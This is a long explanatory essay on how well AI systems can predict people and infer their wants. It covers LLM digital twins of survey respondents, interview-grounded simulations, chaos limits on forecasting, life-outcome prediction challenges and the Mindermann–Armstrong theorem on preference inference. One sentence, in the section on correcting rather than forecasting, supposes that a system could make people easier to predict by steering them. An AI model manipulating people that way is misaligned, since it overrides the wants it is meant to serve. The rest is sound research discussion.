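GPT-4.1 predicted people's answers with an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Much of this gain came from general patterns in how people respond, and two and a half hours of information about the individual added only 0.014. The difference in accuracy between using the full record and using the 14 demographic facts was small enough to be due to chance.

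The full record did raise the correlation, though at 0.197 it is still low, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins given only the demographics both answer 3, so each is off by one point. Twins given the full records answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order, but each is still off by one point. The right order might be enough for a company choosing whom to send a catalogue, but a system that has to decide whether one person would accept a particular outcome needs the actual answer.

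Much of the error comes from twins being too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those GPT-4.1 gave with no information about anyone than to those of the person it was imitating. They were closer still to the answers of a model given only the person's demographics, a pattern the researchers call stereotyping. Twins were more accurate for people who had more education, higher incomes or moderate politics, and for those who attended religious services moderately often.

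Other errors pushed the answers in a consistent direction. The twins' answers expressed more trust in other people than their counterparts' did, and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They also expressed less objection to algorithms in hiring and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. The twins answered perfectly on knowledge questions where many people made mistakes. They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option to a menu makes a similar but better option more popular. Peng and colleagues call this last distortion hyper-rationality. For alignment, consistent biases like these may be worse than answers that are too similar. A planner that consulted such twins about putting an algorithm in charge of hiring would overestimate people's approval.

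Experts had trouble predicting where the twins would go wrong. The researchers asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to forecast the results of five of the experiments, once for humans and once for twins. The human effect fell within the forecasters' margin of error in all five experiments, but the twins' effect did so in only two. People who supervise a system built on simulated citizens may therefore understand the citizens better than they understand the simulations.

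Weak models could explain some of these results, but the team's checks suggest that limited data matter too. GPT-5, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which dates from late 2025, did no better overall than GPT-4.1. The researchers also trained XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees, on other people's real answers to the question it had to predict. Even with the full records and answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Without seeing any answers to the new questions, GPT-4.1 did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people. By that standard, GPT-4.1 did well, and the 500 answers held little information about the new questions. But a more intelligent learner might find patterns in the same records that XGBoost missed.

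Later work has made somewhat better predictions from the same panel's records. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the raw transcript with a learned summary of the answers relevant to each question. With GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of data and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, sorted each record into the person's background, how they make decisions and how they evaluate things, and gained about 1.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and the slightly larger GPT-5.4-mini. Both projects predicted answers to questions from the original panel study, which are more similar to the rest of the record than the Columbia team's new questions are.

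### Agents built from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives a more favourable picture. In the study, 1,052 American adults each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked for their life story and their views on social issues, and asked follow-up questions. They also took a personality test, played games for real money, and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

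The first version of this work used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, making it one of the few tests of how well a late-2026 model predicts individuals. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each person and measured how often it chose that person's exact answer on 150 survey questions. It was right 60.4% of the time with demographics alone, 69.4% with the interview, and 72.8% with both the interview and the person's other survey answers. They withheld the answers to the tested questions and dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview.

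Opus 5.5 did more than look up answers in the interviews. The researchers estimated that an interview stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions studying full time, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

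Park and colleagues looked for the distortions that the Columbia team had found. Given only demographics, Opus 5.5 matched the person's answer 61% of the time and matched the answer of a model given no information about the person 75% of the time. Given interviews and surveys, it matched the person 73% of the time and the uninformed model 64% of the time. So in this study, individual data made the predictions more specific to the person. Seven of eight statistical distortions also shrank by roughly half, including the exaggeration of experimental effects. In five experiments, the typical simulated effect was 8.2 times the real one with demographics alone and still 4.9 times the real one with the full data.

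The eighth distortion, hyper-rationality, did not shrink, and it showed up in the games. In the dictator game, for example, a player receives money and decides how much to share with a stranger. Across five such games, Opus 5.5's average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The players were more predictable than these errors suggest, since their choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21. The two-hour interviews about people's lives therefore helped Opus 5.5 predict their survey answers but not their choices about money in these games.

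Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. The study's design and data collection predate the company. Other researchers can apply to use the survey data and the simulated answers.

### Why the scores are so far apart

One team reports "85% accurate" and another "correlation 0.20" mostly because they scored predictions differently and asked different questions.

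The 85% comes from the first version of the interview study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Dividing avoids penalizing a model for failing to predict answers that people would have changed anyway. In the current version, participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The best simulation matched 72.8% of their first answers, so one could say it is 92% as accurate as the people themselves (72.8 / 79.5 = 0.92).

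The same division also flatters much worse predictions. The last column of this table uses a stricter measure, which gives no credit for matching the most common answer and full credit for matching people's own consistency:

| Prediction | Exact matches | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
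| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Always picking the most popular answer, without using any information about the individual, scores 75% after the division. The best simulation scores 92%, which closes about two thirds of the gap between 75% and 100%. This is a strong result, but the 92% score makes it look closer to perfect than it is.

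A model can also predict people's answers more accurately than their own consistency would suggest. Suppose someone says "yes" to a question nine times out of ten and "no" otherwise. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.9 by 0.82 gives the model a score of about 110%. A model could therefore score 100% and still have more to learn about the person.

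The choice of score greatly affects how accurate the Columbia twins appear. Peng and colleagues note that an earlier test of twins from the same panel reported an average accuracy of 72%, or 88% after dividing by people's consistency. That test did not compare them with twins built only from demographics. When the Columbia team made that comparison on new questions, twins built from the full record had almost no advantage.

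Correlations vary in the same way. The first interview study calculated them across questions for each person, while the Columbia team calculated them across people for each question. Nearly everyone trusts firefighters more than telemarketers, so a model that knows nothing about Fred can still put many of his answers in the right order. Predicting whether Fred trusts firefighters more than his neighbour does is much harder. Similarly, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that many models predicting personality scores from people's writing had low average errors simply because they stayed close to typical scores. GPT-4 was the best exception, but only for some traits.

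The questions themselves probably explain much of the difference that remains after allowing for all this. Attitudes to politics, religion and family are correlated, so knowing some helps to predict the others. Park and colleagues trained decision trees on other participants' answers, and these scored 72.6%, almost exactly the same as the best simulation. The Columbia team's decision trees did poorly on their new questions, which suggests that those questions are harder to predict from such records by any method. People may also answer unfamiliar questions less consistently, and the Columbia scores do not correct for that. Opus 5.5 is much newer than GPT-4.1 and may be better at the task. Running it on the Columbia questions would help to separate these explanations.

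### Centaur and choices in the laboratory

Besides survey answers, psychologists have decades of records of people making choices. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* in 2025, describes a model of the same name that predicts such choices. It is a version of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Many of the tasks are simple and repetitive, such as repeatedly choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Given a description of the task and a person's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

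The researchers hoped that Centaur would also help to explain how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that they took its match with human behaviour as a sign of a deeper match with human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues instead that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. Centaur does not specify a mechanism of thought, and the same training could fit a model to data that did not come from humans.

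This objection hardly matters for predicting the next choice in a slot-machine game. It matters more for coherent extrapolated volition, because a model can be excellent at continuing a pattern of choices without understanding how the person would change their mind. Centaur's skill also did not carry over to a nearby task. When Peng and colleagues used it as the basis for digital twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1, although they say its older Llama base model or their own formatting may be the reason.

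### Familiar questions about the present

Models do best on questions that people have already answered many times in public. Morris, Leff and Enns found in the Verasight report *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was wrong by as much as 12.8 points, and using newer models did not help. The Columbia team saw the same pattern with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment.

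A superintelligence deciding about the dam would mostly face unfamiliar questions, and the most important may be ones no pollster has thought of.

These tests were also easier than forecasting because Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, was reproducing answers that people gave in the summer of 2024. It may have learned from its training data what Americans thought then and afterwards. The Senate races were a real forecast, but only of a vote a short time away, and predictions over years raise further difficulties.

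In all of these studies, the person reads a question and answers it within minutes. None of the researchers had a model predict how someone would judge a new job or town, and then waited until the person had lived with it. Nor did any of them have a model predict what a participant would conclude after a month of reading and argument, and then pay the participant to spend that month. Such a study would be expensive but quite possible. For comparison, the interview participants received $60 each for the two-hour conversation and the first round of surveys and games.

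## How far ahead can people and the world be predicted?

The people in the interview study had two weeks to change their minds, but the dam would stand for eighty years. Greater intelligence helps much more with some of the forecasts behind a decision like building a dam than with others.

The obstacle to prediction may be missing data, too little computing power, or physical limits, as with spread in a person's wants. A superintelligence would have better data and more computing power than people, but it would face the same physical limits.

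### How errors grow

Chaos is the best understood of the physical limits. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, and so does any error in measuring that state:

error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt)

Here error(0) is the error at the start, t is the time since then, and λ is a growth rate that depends on the system. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of size M, the forecast stays useful until

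T = (1/λ) × ln(M / error(0))

Measuring ten times as precisely divides error(0) by ten, which adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to T. The gain is the same however good the measurements already were. If errors double every day, for example, ten times the precision adds 3.3 days, and adding 33 days requires measurements ten billion times as precise. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call these logarithmic returns. By contrast, the error of a clock that gains a second a day grows only in proportion to time, so a clock ten times as accurate stays within a minute of the right time for ten times as long.

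### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, applies the law to a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The board is flat and frictionless, the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine launching the ball twice, along parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. The two paths strike the curved edge of a disk, of radius R, at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. A bounce doubles that difference, just as turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by two. The paths therefore separate at an angle of at least 2d/R, and by the time they have crossed a gap of length L to the next disk, they are at least L × 2d/R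 apart:

new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error = (2 × 5 / 2) × old error = 5 × old error

Suppose the initial error is the width of an atom, about 10^-10 m. After 12 bounces it has grown to 5^12 × 10^-10 m, or about 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. If one path hits the next disk dead centre, the other misses it.

Aiming ten times as precisely lets a player predict ln(10)/ln(5), or about 1.4, more bounces. A player who aims to within a millimetre loses track of the ball after two bounces, and aiming to within an atom's width, ten million times as precisely, adds only ten more. Quantum mechanics prevents further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain, which ruins the forecast after a similar number of bounces. Calculating the ball's quantum state doesn't help either, because after a few more bounces it gives only probabilities spread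 across almost the whole board.

Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with sharper cameras and more exact machining might do better than people at eight bounces. By the same arithmetic, it would have to place the ball to within about 50 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair. So a superintelligence could be better than people at this game, but its advantage would disappear within a few bounces.

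### Two weeks of weather

The atmosphere is harder to predict than the pinball law implies, because its errors grow at many rates rather than one. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) explains an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made in 1969. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm double about every three days. If those were the only errors, measuring ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by ten days. But errors in the clouds inside the storm double faster, errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still, and these small errors spread to larger scales.

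Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models, and treat the air in each box as uniform. Suppose such a model forecasts storms well for 7 days. Halving the width of the boxes removes some error, but the errors that remain are at a smaller scale. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days, and so on:

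7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

An infinitely powerful computer could therefore predict only twice as far ahead as the original horizon, unless its starting data had no error at all. Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody had rigorously proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way. He also pointed out that two weeks is an average, and that some states of the atmosphere are much more predictable than others. Forecasters find out which by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. The weather that week is predictable if the forecasts stay close together rather than scattering. Relief agencies now send food and medicine before a storm if the share of forecasts predicting disaster passes a threshold they set in advance.

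Later work suggests that the two-week figure may partly reflect poor data. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to forecast the weather of 2020 retrospectively. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times, this reduced the ten-day error by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of forecasts, where they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather, some skill lasted for 33 days.

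This result is evidence that good enough starting conditions exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them in advance, because nobody can fit starting conditions to weather that hasn't happened yet. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%. But when they fitted the starting conditions to only the first 14 days, the forecasts stayed better than ordinary ones until nearly day 30, which would be odd if the fitting had only reproduced the weather it was fitted to.

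AI weather models have already overturned one confident claim about the limits of prediction, an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10^30 years of data. Today's models train on about 40 years of data and beat the best physics-based models on many measures, up to two weeks ahead. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, think a major reason is that the training data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. The models learn the average effect of those motions on large weather patterns without having to track them. When the team used versions of Pangu-Weather that advance in shorter steps, and so include faster changes, the forecasts got worse. They were useful for 9.3 days with one-day steps, but for only 2.0 days with one-hour steps.

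This suggests that a system might forecast how a town will come to regard its dam from broad features, such as how earlier towns came to regard theirs, without simulating anyone's brain. But the atmosphere obeyed the same laws throughout the 40 years the weather models learned from, and the models still do poorly on extremes unlike any in their records. They also understate how fast very small errors grow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask how this affects probability forecasts, which depend on getting that growth right. The same question applies to Yudkowsky's plan, which relies on the system detecting where its predictions diverge.

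### Is the brain chaotic?

In *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson also collect evidence about chaos in people, from single nerve cells to whole societies. In one network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about its state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. During an epileptic seizure, uncertainty about the brain's state doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At half a second per doubling, an error grows a thousandfold in five seconds, and measuring the brain's starting state ten times more precisely extends the prediction by less than two seconds.

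They conclude that wherever the brain behaves chaotically, nobody can predict the details for more than about a second. Even a copy of a brain as exact as physics allows would soon behave differently from the original. If that is right, the emulated person in Christiano's 2012 definition is only one of an enormous number of people Fred might have become after a million years of thought, and a slightly different starting state would have produced another.

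The evidence for chaos in ordinary brain activity is much weaker than the evidence from seizures. Researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings from the scalps of healthy people show chaos or just noise, though either would make prediction hard. Nerve cells move in and out of chaos. When a light flashes slowly, the retina responds the same way to every flash. Above 9 flashes a second the response alternates between two patterns, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is chaotic at rest and settles into a regular rhythm when the animal smells something it knows.

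It is also unclear whether uncertainty about atoms ever affects behaviour. It would do so only if every level, from proteins to cells to networks, amplified the errors of the level below. If any level averages them out, they don't reach the levels above. This happens in computers, where a bit is 0 or 1 whatever its individual atoms are doing. AI Impacts thinks that errors are likely to be amplified at every level in at least some parts of the brain some of the time, but offers no proof. The group also calls the stronger claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in general "clearly false".

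Recordings from inside the skull fit this mixed picture. In *A week in the life of the human brain*, Wang describes electrodes that recorded continuously from 20 people for 3 to 12 days while they talked, slept and used their phones. Their brain networks kept returning to stable states that predicted what the people were doing. When someone switched activities, the networks changed rapidly and chaotically. This would make the switch harder to predict than the activity on either side of it. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* gives a possible reason for this mixture. Artificial neural networks work best on the boundary between order and disorder. If the connections are too strong, a small signal sets off every unit, and if they are too weak, even a large signal dies out.

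### What stays predictable

Some features of a chaotic system can be predicted even when its details can't. Nobody can forecast the temperature in a valley at noon on a particular day forty years from now, but July there will very probably be warmer than January. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) applies this to people and suggests that even when nobody can predict what a person will do, the probabilities of their possible actions may be predictable.

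Probabilities are enough for many decisions, as they were in the expected-score calculation for the dam. Some judgements also hardly vary between possible futures. In forty years, almost none of the townspeople will want the dam above their houses to burst. A system can rely on people not wanting to be killed without predicting what each of them will think or do.

Close decisions are harder to predict. With the invented numbers for the dam, the decision depended on how much losing the valley would come to bother the townspeople. That could depend on a popular song about the valley, or on one schoolteacher who takes every class to walk there. If thousands of people formed their opinions separately, such accidents would mostly cancel out. But people copy each other, so one accident can change a whole town's opinion.

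Heninger and Johnson describe two ways in which even the probabilities can become unpredictable. The probabilities may drift chaotically, or the system may have several very different patterns of behaviour and settle into one depending on small details at the start. A town might settle into pride in its dam or lasting resentment of it, and a forecaster could know both possibilities well without knowing which would happen. Yudkowsky's "spread" covers this kind of uncertainty. More intelligence would help a forecaster recognise that both outcomes were possible, which is valuable, but might not help it predict which one would occur.

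AI Impacts is cautious about claiming that whole societies behave chaotically. The clearest case it found is road traffic, where flow rates can vary chaotically. It distrusts the evidence from financial markets, because anyone who found a usable pattern there would trade on it until it disappeared.

### Correcting in place of forecasting

A common reply to arguments from chaos is that people have built dams and landed on the Moon in the same chaotic world, so chaos doesn't rule out long plans. The sceptic therefore has to show that humans have already found most of the world's regularities, leaving little for a better mind to discover. Nobody has shown this, and the success of AI weather models trained on 40 years of data is evidence against it.

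The pinball calculation still sets a limit for any intelligence, but the reply shows that a limit on forecasting one thing is a poor guide to what an agent can achieve. Heninger describes how good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a high-scoring ramp that returns it to them, and avoid the parts of the board where the motion is chaotic. They do this without predicting long series of bounces.

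An agent can also make corrections as it goes. A cyclist cannot forecast the next minute's wobbles but can ride for hours by correcting each one as it comes. According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system this way requires corrections that act on the same kind of thing as the disturbances and arrive before the disturbances grow too large. Weather control, for instance, would need new adjustments every day. If uncertainty in a brain starts with its atoms, complete control would require tiny, precisely placed changes inside the skull more than once a second.

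For the dam, correcting means measuring the river with gauges and opening gates when the water rises. It also means asking the townspeople every year how they feel about the dam and changing how it runs in response. A system that does this only needs a forecast that holds until its next correction, rather than for eighty years. But nobody can undo the flooding of the valley. Long forecasts matter most for irreversible choices like this, which also give a system the least chance to learn from its mistakes. Correcting people is also more troubling, since a system could make them easier to predict by steering them.

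### Does intelligence help less with long-term goals?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing*, expect a more intelligent forecaster's advantage to grow at first as forecasts reach further ahead, and then to shrink. A simple rule predicts tomorrow's weather fairly well. A sophisticated model is far better than any simple rule a few days ahead, but months ahead both do about as well as the historical average. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied unusually good forecasters and advises spending effort in a "Goldilocks zone" between questions that are too easy and questions nobody can answer.

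They conclude that an AI would have a much smaller advantage at running a company or a country than at engineering. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second would have much advantage over the first.

Barak and Edelman cite the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, economists 1.0, lawyers and judges 0.9, members of parliament 0.7, and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman take this to mean that the jobs with the longest horizons demand less of the ability these tests measure.

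The data support that only weakly. Voters and boards choose leaders partly for charm, connections and stamina, so politicians could score lower than doctors even if intelligence helped equally in both jobs. Among chief executives, those with larger firms scored higher, about 0.85 standard deviations above the average at firms with at least 250 employees and about 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24. Differences of half a standard deviation between people are also little evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

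In its reply, AI Impacts agrees that each further bit of intelligence helps less when a system is chaotic. But it denies that long-term decisions therefore need less skill, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is also difficult. It also thinks that how chaotic a system is indicates its predictability better than the length of the forecast alone. A forecaster could track a slow, regular process for centuries but lose track of a pinball in seconds. And it considers it unlikely that humans with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence, since humans do badly at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. On this view, a superintelligence's advantage at long horizons is smaller than people might expect, but well above zero.

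### Predicting how lives turn out

The best-known test of how well human lives can be predicted in practice is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, whose results appeared in 2020. It used a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families from a child's birth. Researchers received the data up to age 9 and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, six years later. These included the child's school grades, whether someone in the household had lost a job, and whether the household had struggled to pay for necessities.

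A score of 1 meant perfect predictions, and 0 meant predictions no better than giving everyone the average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best of the teams' 160 models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. The winners only modestly beat a simple formula with four expert-chosen variables.

Six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) predicted 484 outcomes from the same study. The researchers prepared more than 15,000 variables from the earlier years and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median score was 0.03, so the typical prediction error was only about 1.5% smaller than from guessing the average every time. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing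 the average.

| Outcome at age 15 | Score |
|---|---|
| Main caregiver married to the child's other parent | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median outcome about a parent only | 0.11 |
| Median outcome about the child only | 0.02 |

The best-predicted outcomes were mostly things that change slowly. For example, a formula using only sex and height at 9 predicted height at 15 almost as well as the best of the thousands of models. Across all the outcomes, the winning model typically scored only 0.01 more than a formula with a single variable. Scales that combined several answers were somewhat more predictable, with a median score of 0.06 compared with 0.02 for everything else, presumably because chance influences on individual answers partly cancel out.

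A superintelligence could score higher than this. Cantrell and colleagues had only 2,121 families to learn from, because they saved the other half of the sample for a final check. They used standard methods and left out the newest ones, including models already trained on many other tables of data. The families filled in questionnaires every few years, but nobody recorded their conversations or observed the child at school.

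A language model does better on a different task, predicting the next event in a person's life. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) turned the records of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey into written lists of events, such as finishing school, marrying or falling ill, and trained an existing language model on them. Given someone's life up to a random point, the model predicted the next kind of event correctly 61.6% of the time, and both the event and the person's age 35.3% of the time. The best older method scored 58.2% and 15.0%, so most of the improvement was in timing. Some events are easy to guess. For example, people who start military service nearly always finish it next.

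Liu and colleagues then had the model predict the rest of each person's recorded life, which covered 23 years on average. About 63% of the kinds of event that appeared in either the real or the predicted life appeared in both. Turning a predicted life into the real one took about eight changes, compared with 20 or more for other methods. Eight is still a lot, since whole biographies in another of the team's tests averaged only 17 events. When the model was given a future event and had to predict its date, it was wrong by 4.2 years on average. It captured the usual pattern of German lives much better than the course of any one life.

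Liu and colleagues predicted lives that had already happened. It is hard to test twenty-year forecasts any other way, since a model released in 2026 cannot have a twenty-year record before 2046. Tests on old data are the best substitute, but they assume that the next twenty years will resemble the last twenty, and they can overstate the accuracy of a model that learned the later history in training.

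Better records do not necessarily make people's lives predictable, even a few years ahead. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) reports that teams in a prediction challenge found it hard to predict who in the Netherlands would have a child within three years. They had government records covering the whole population, among the most detailed in the world, and a survey that included 1,382 people whose outcomes the organisers knew.

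It is hard to tell which kind of limit is responsible. More computing power alone seems unlikely to help much with the American families, since thousands of elaborate models barely beat one variable. Physics must play some part in births, because conception depends on chance events inside the body. But there is evidence that the right data can matter more than the amount. Cantrell and colleagues cite a comparison by Sivak and colleagues in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than far larger government registers did, largely because it recorded whether people intended to have children.

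## Would perfect prediction of behaviour reveal what people want?

Suppose a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what Fred would do or say after any series of experiences, so that chaos, scarce data and slow computers don't limit its predictions. Christiano asked whether the machine could then work out what Fred wants, even approximately, and called this the "easy goal inference problem". It is easy only compared with the real problem, in which nobody has such a table. Christiano thought even the easy problem was still wide open.

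The table includes what Fred says he wants now and what he would say after learning more or reflecting for a year, but it doesn't show which of these answers counts. In his designs, Christiano stipulates that it is whatever a modelled person concludes after deliberating. Someone who wants to infer what Fred wants from his ordinary behaviour needs another way to choose among the answers.

### Copying people and improving on them

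If a machine only has to imitate people, a more accurate model is always better. A perfect model of an engineer would design dams as well as the engineer does, mistakes included. But people hope that a superintelligence will design better dams than any engineer. To do that, it has to know what the engineer was trying to achieve and which choices were mistakes. It needs an error model, a description of how a person's choices depart from what would best serve their wants. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair", because it determines which parts of human behaviour the machine keeps and which it throws away.

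Ordinary training can't supply an error model, meaning an account of which parts of a person's behaviour were mistakes. Training selects for accurate prediction, and two models can predict the same behaviour with different error models. If Fred gambles every Friday, a model in which he loves gambling and a model in which he can't stop himself may both predict every visit to the casino.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses people's behaviour to infer a reward function, a rule that represents what someone wants by giving each state or action a number. Researchers usually assume that people tend to pick better options and otherwise err at random. This very simple error model works well for narrow tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance,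 hills, safety and scenery. The project improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Most travellers know where they are going and choose sensible routes, so the error model is roughly right.

Many human mistakes are not random, and then the same method can go badly wrong. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café, not knowing it has closed. A system that assumes people know all the relevant facts would infer that this person wanted a walk. They also describe Alice, who has nine days to write a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day, and they simulate two systems that observe her. One treated her as rational apart from random slips, and after six days it was very confident that finishing the paper mattered less to her than avoiding the work. The other allowed that she might be a procrastinator, and it never became confident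 of that conclusion.

Checking a model's predictions may not reveal that it is wrong about what someone wants. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring jobs predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes their real goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong could predict fewer actions correctly.

### Three explanations of an apple

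Better data might seem to be the cure, but a 2018 theorem rules this out. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of two things, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is everything that turns wants into actions, including intelligence, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's behaviour, π:

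p(R) = π

An observer sees π and wants to know R. To see the difficulty, suppose someone offers Fred an apple and a pear, and he takes the apple. Here are three explanations:

| How Fred chooses | Value of apple | Value of pear | What he would rather have |
|---|---|---|---|
| He takes the fruit he values most | 1 | 0 | Apple |
| He takes the fruit he values least | −1 | 0 | Pear |
| He takes the apple whatever he values | 0 | 0 | No preference |

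All three predict his choice perfectly, but a helper who believed the second explanation would take away his apple and give him the pear.

More observations don't help, because each explanation can be extended to everything Fred ever does. Asking him doesn't help either. If he says that he likes apples, the anti-rational explanation treats this as one more action and takes it to be the answer he least wanted to give. In general, if a planner p and a reward function R fit someone's behaviour, there is an opposite planner, −p, that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

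−p(−R) = p(R) = π

so the opposite planner with the opposite wants fits equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong also prove that for any behaviour and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, since a planner can simply ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, then, a complete table of Fred's behaviour does not exclude a single hypothesis about what he wants.

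The rational explanation is also wrong about Fred, though it sounds the most sensible of the three. When it is extended to all his behaviour, it gives a value of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. It implies that he asked for box A because he wanted the empty box, and that someone who locks themselves out in the rain wanted to get wet. Under this explanation nobody ever makes a mistake, so a machine that accepted it could only copy people.

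A helper can't solve this problem by being cautious. Suppose Fred's value for each fruit could be anything from −1 to 1. The worst mistake is to give him a fruit he values at −1 when he values the other at 1, a loss of 2. If the helper tosses a coin instead, the expected loss in that case is 1, half the maximum. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an earlier theorem showing that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the maximum while every reward function remains possible.

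### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists also have endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this rule, known as Occam's razor, does not solve the problem here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Fred's behaviour has a billion characters. Any explanation that fits his behaviour must be at least about that long, because applying its planner to its reward function produces the behaviour. The three bad explanations are almost exactly that long, since each consists of the program for Fred's behaviour plus a few lines, such as "do whatever this program does, and value nothing". So no explanation can be much simpler than these. Even if a machine found the right explanation, the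 opposite one would be almost equally simple, since it differs by only two minus signs.

They also argue, less formally, that a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than bad ones, because it has to identify the person's mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program can reproduce the prices people offered without classifying any of them as errors, but a sensible explanation has to identify the errors and how large each one was. Standards for what counts as an error also vary between cultures and individuals, and some participants in a classic study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

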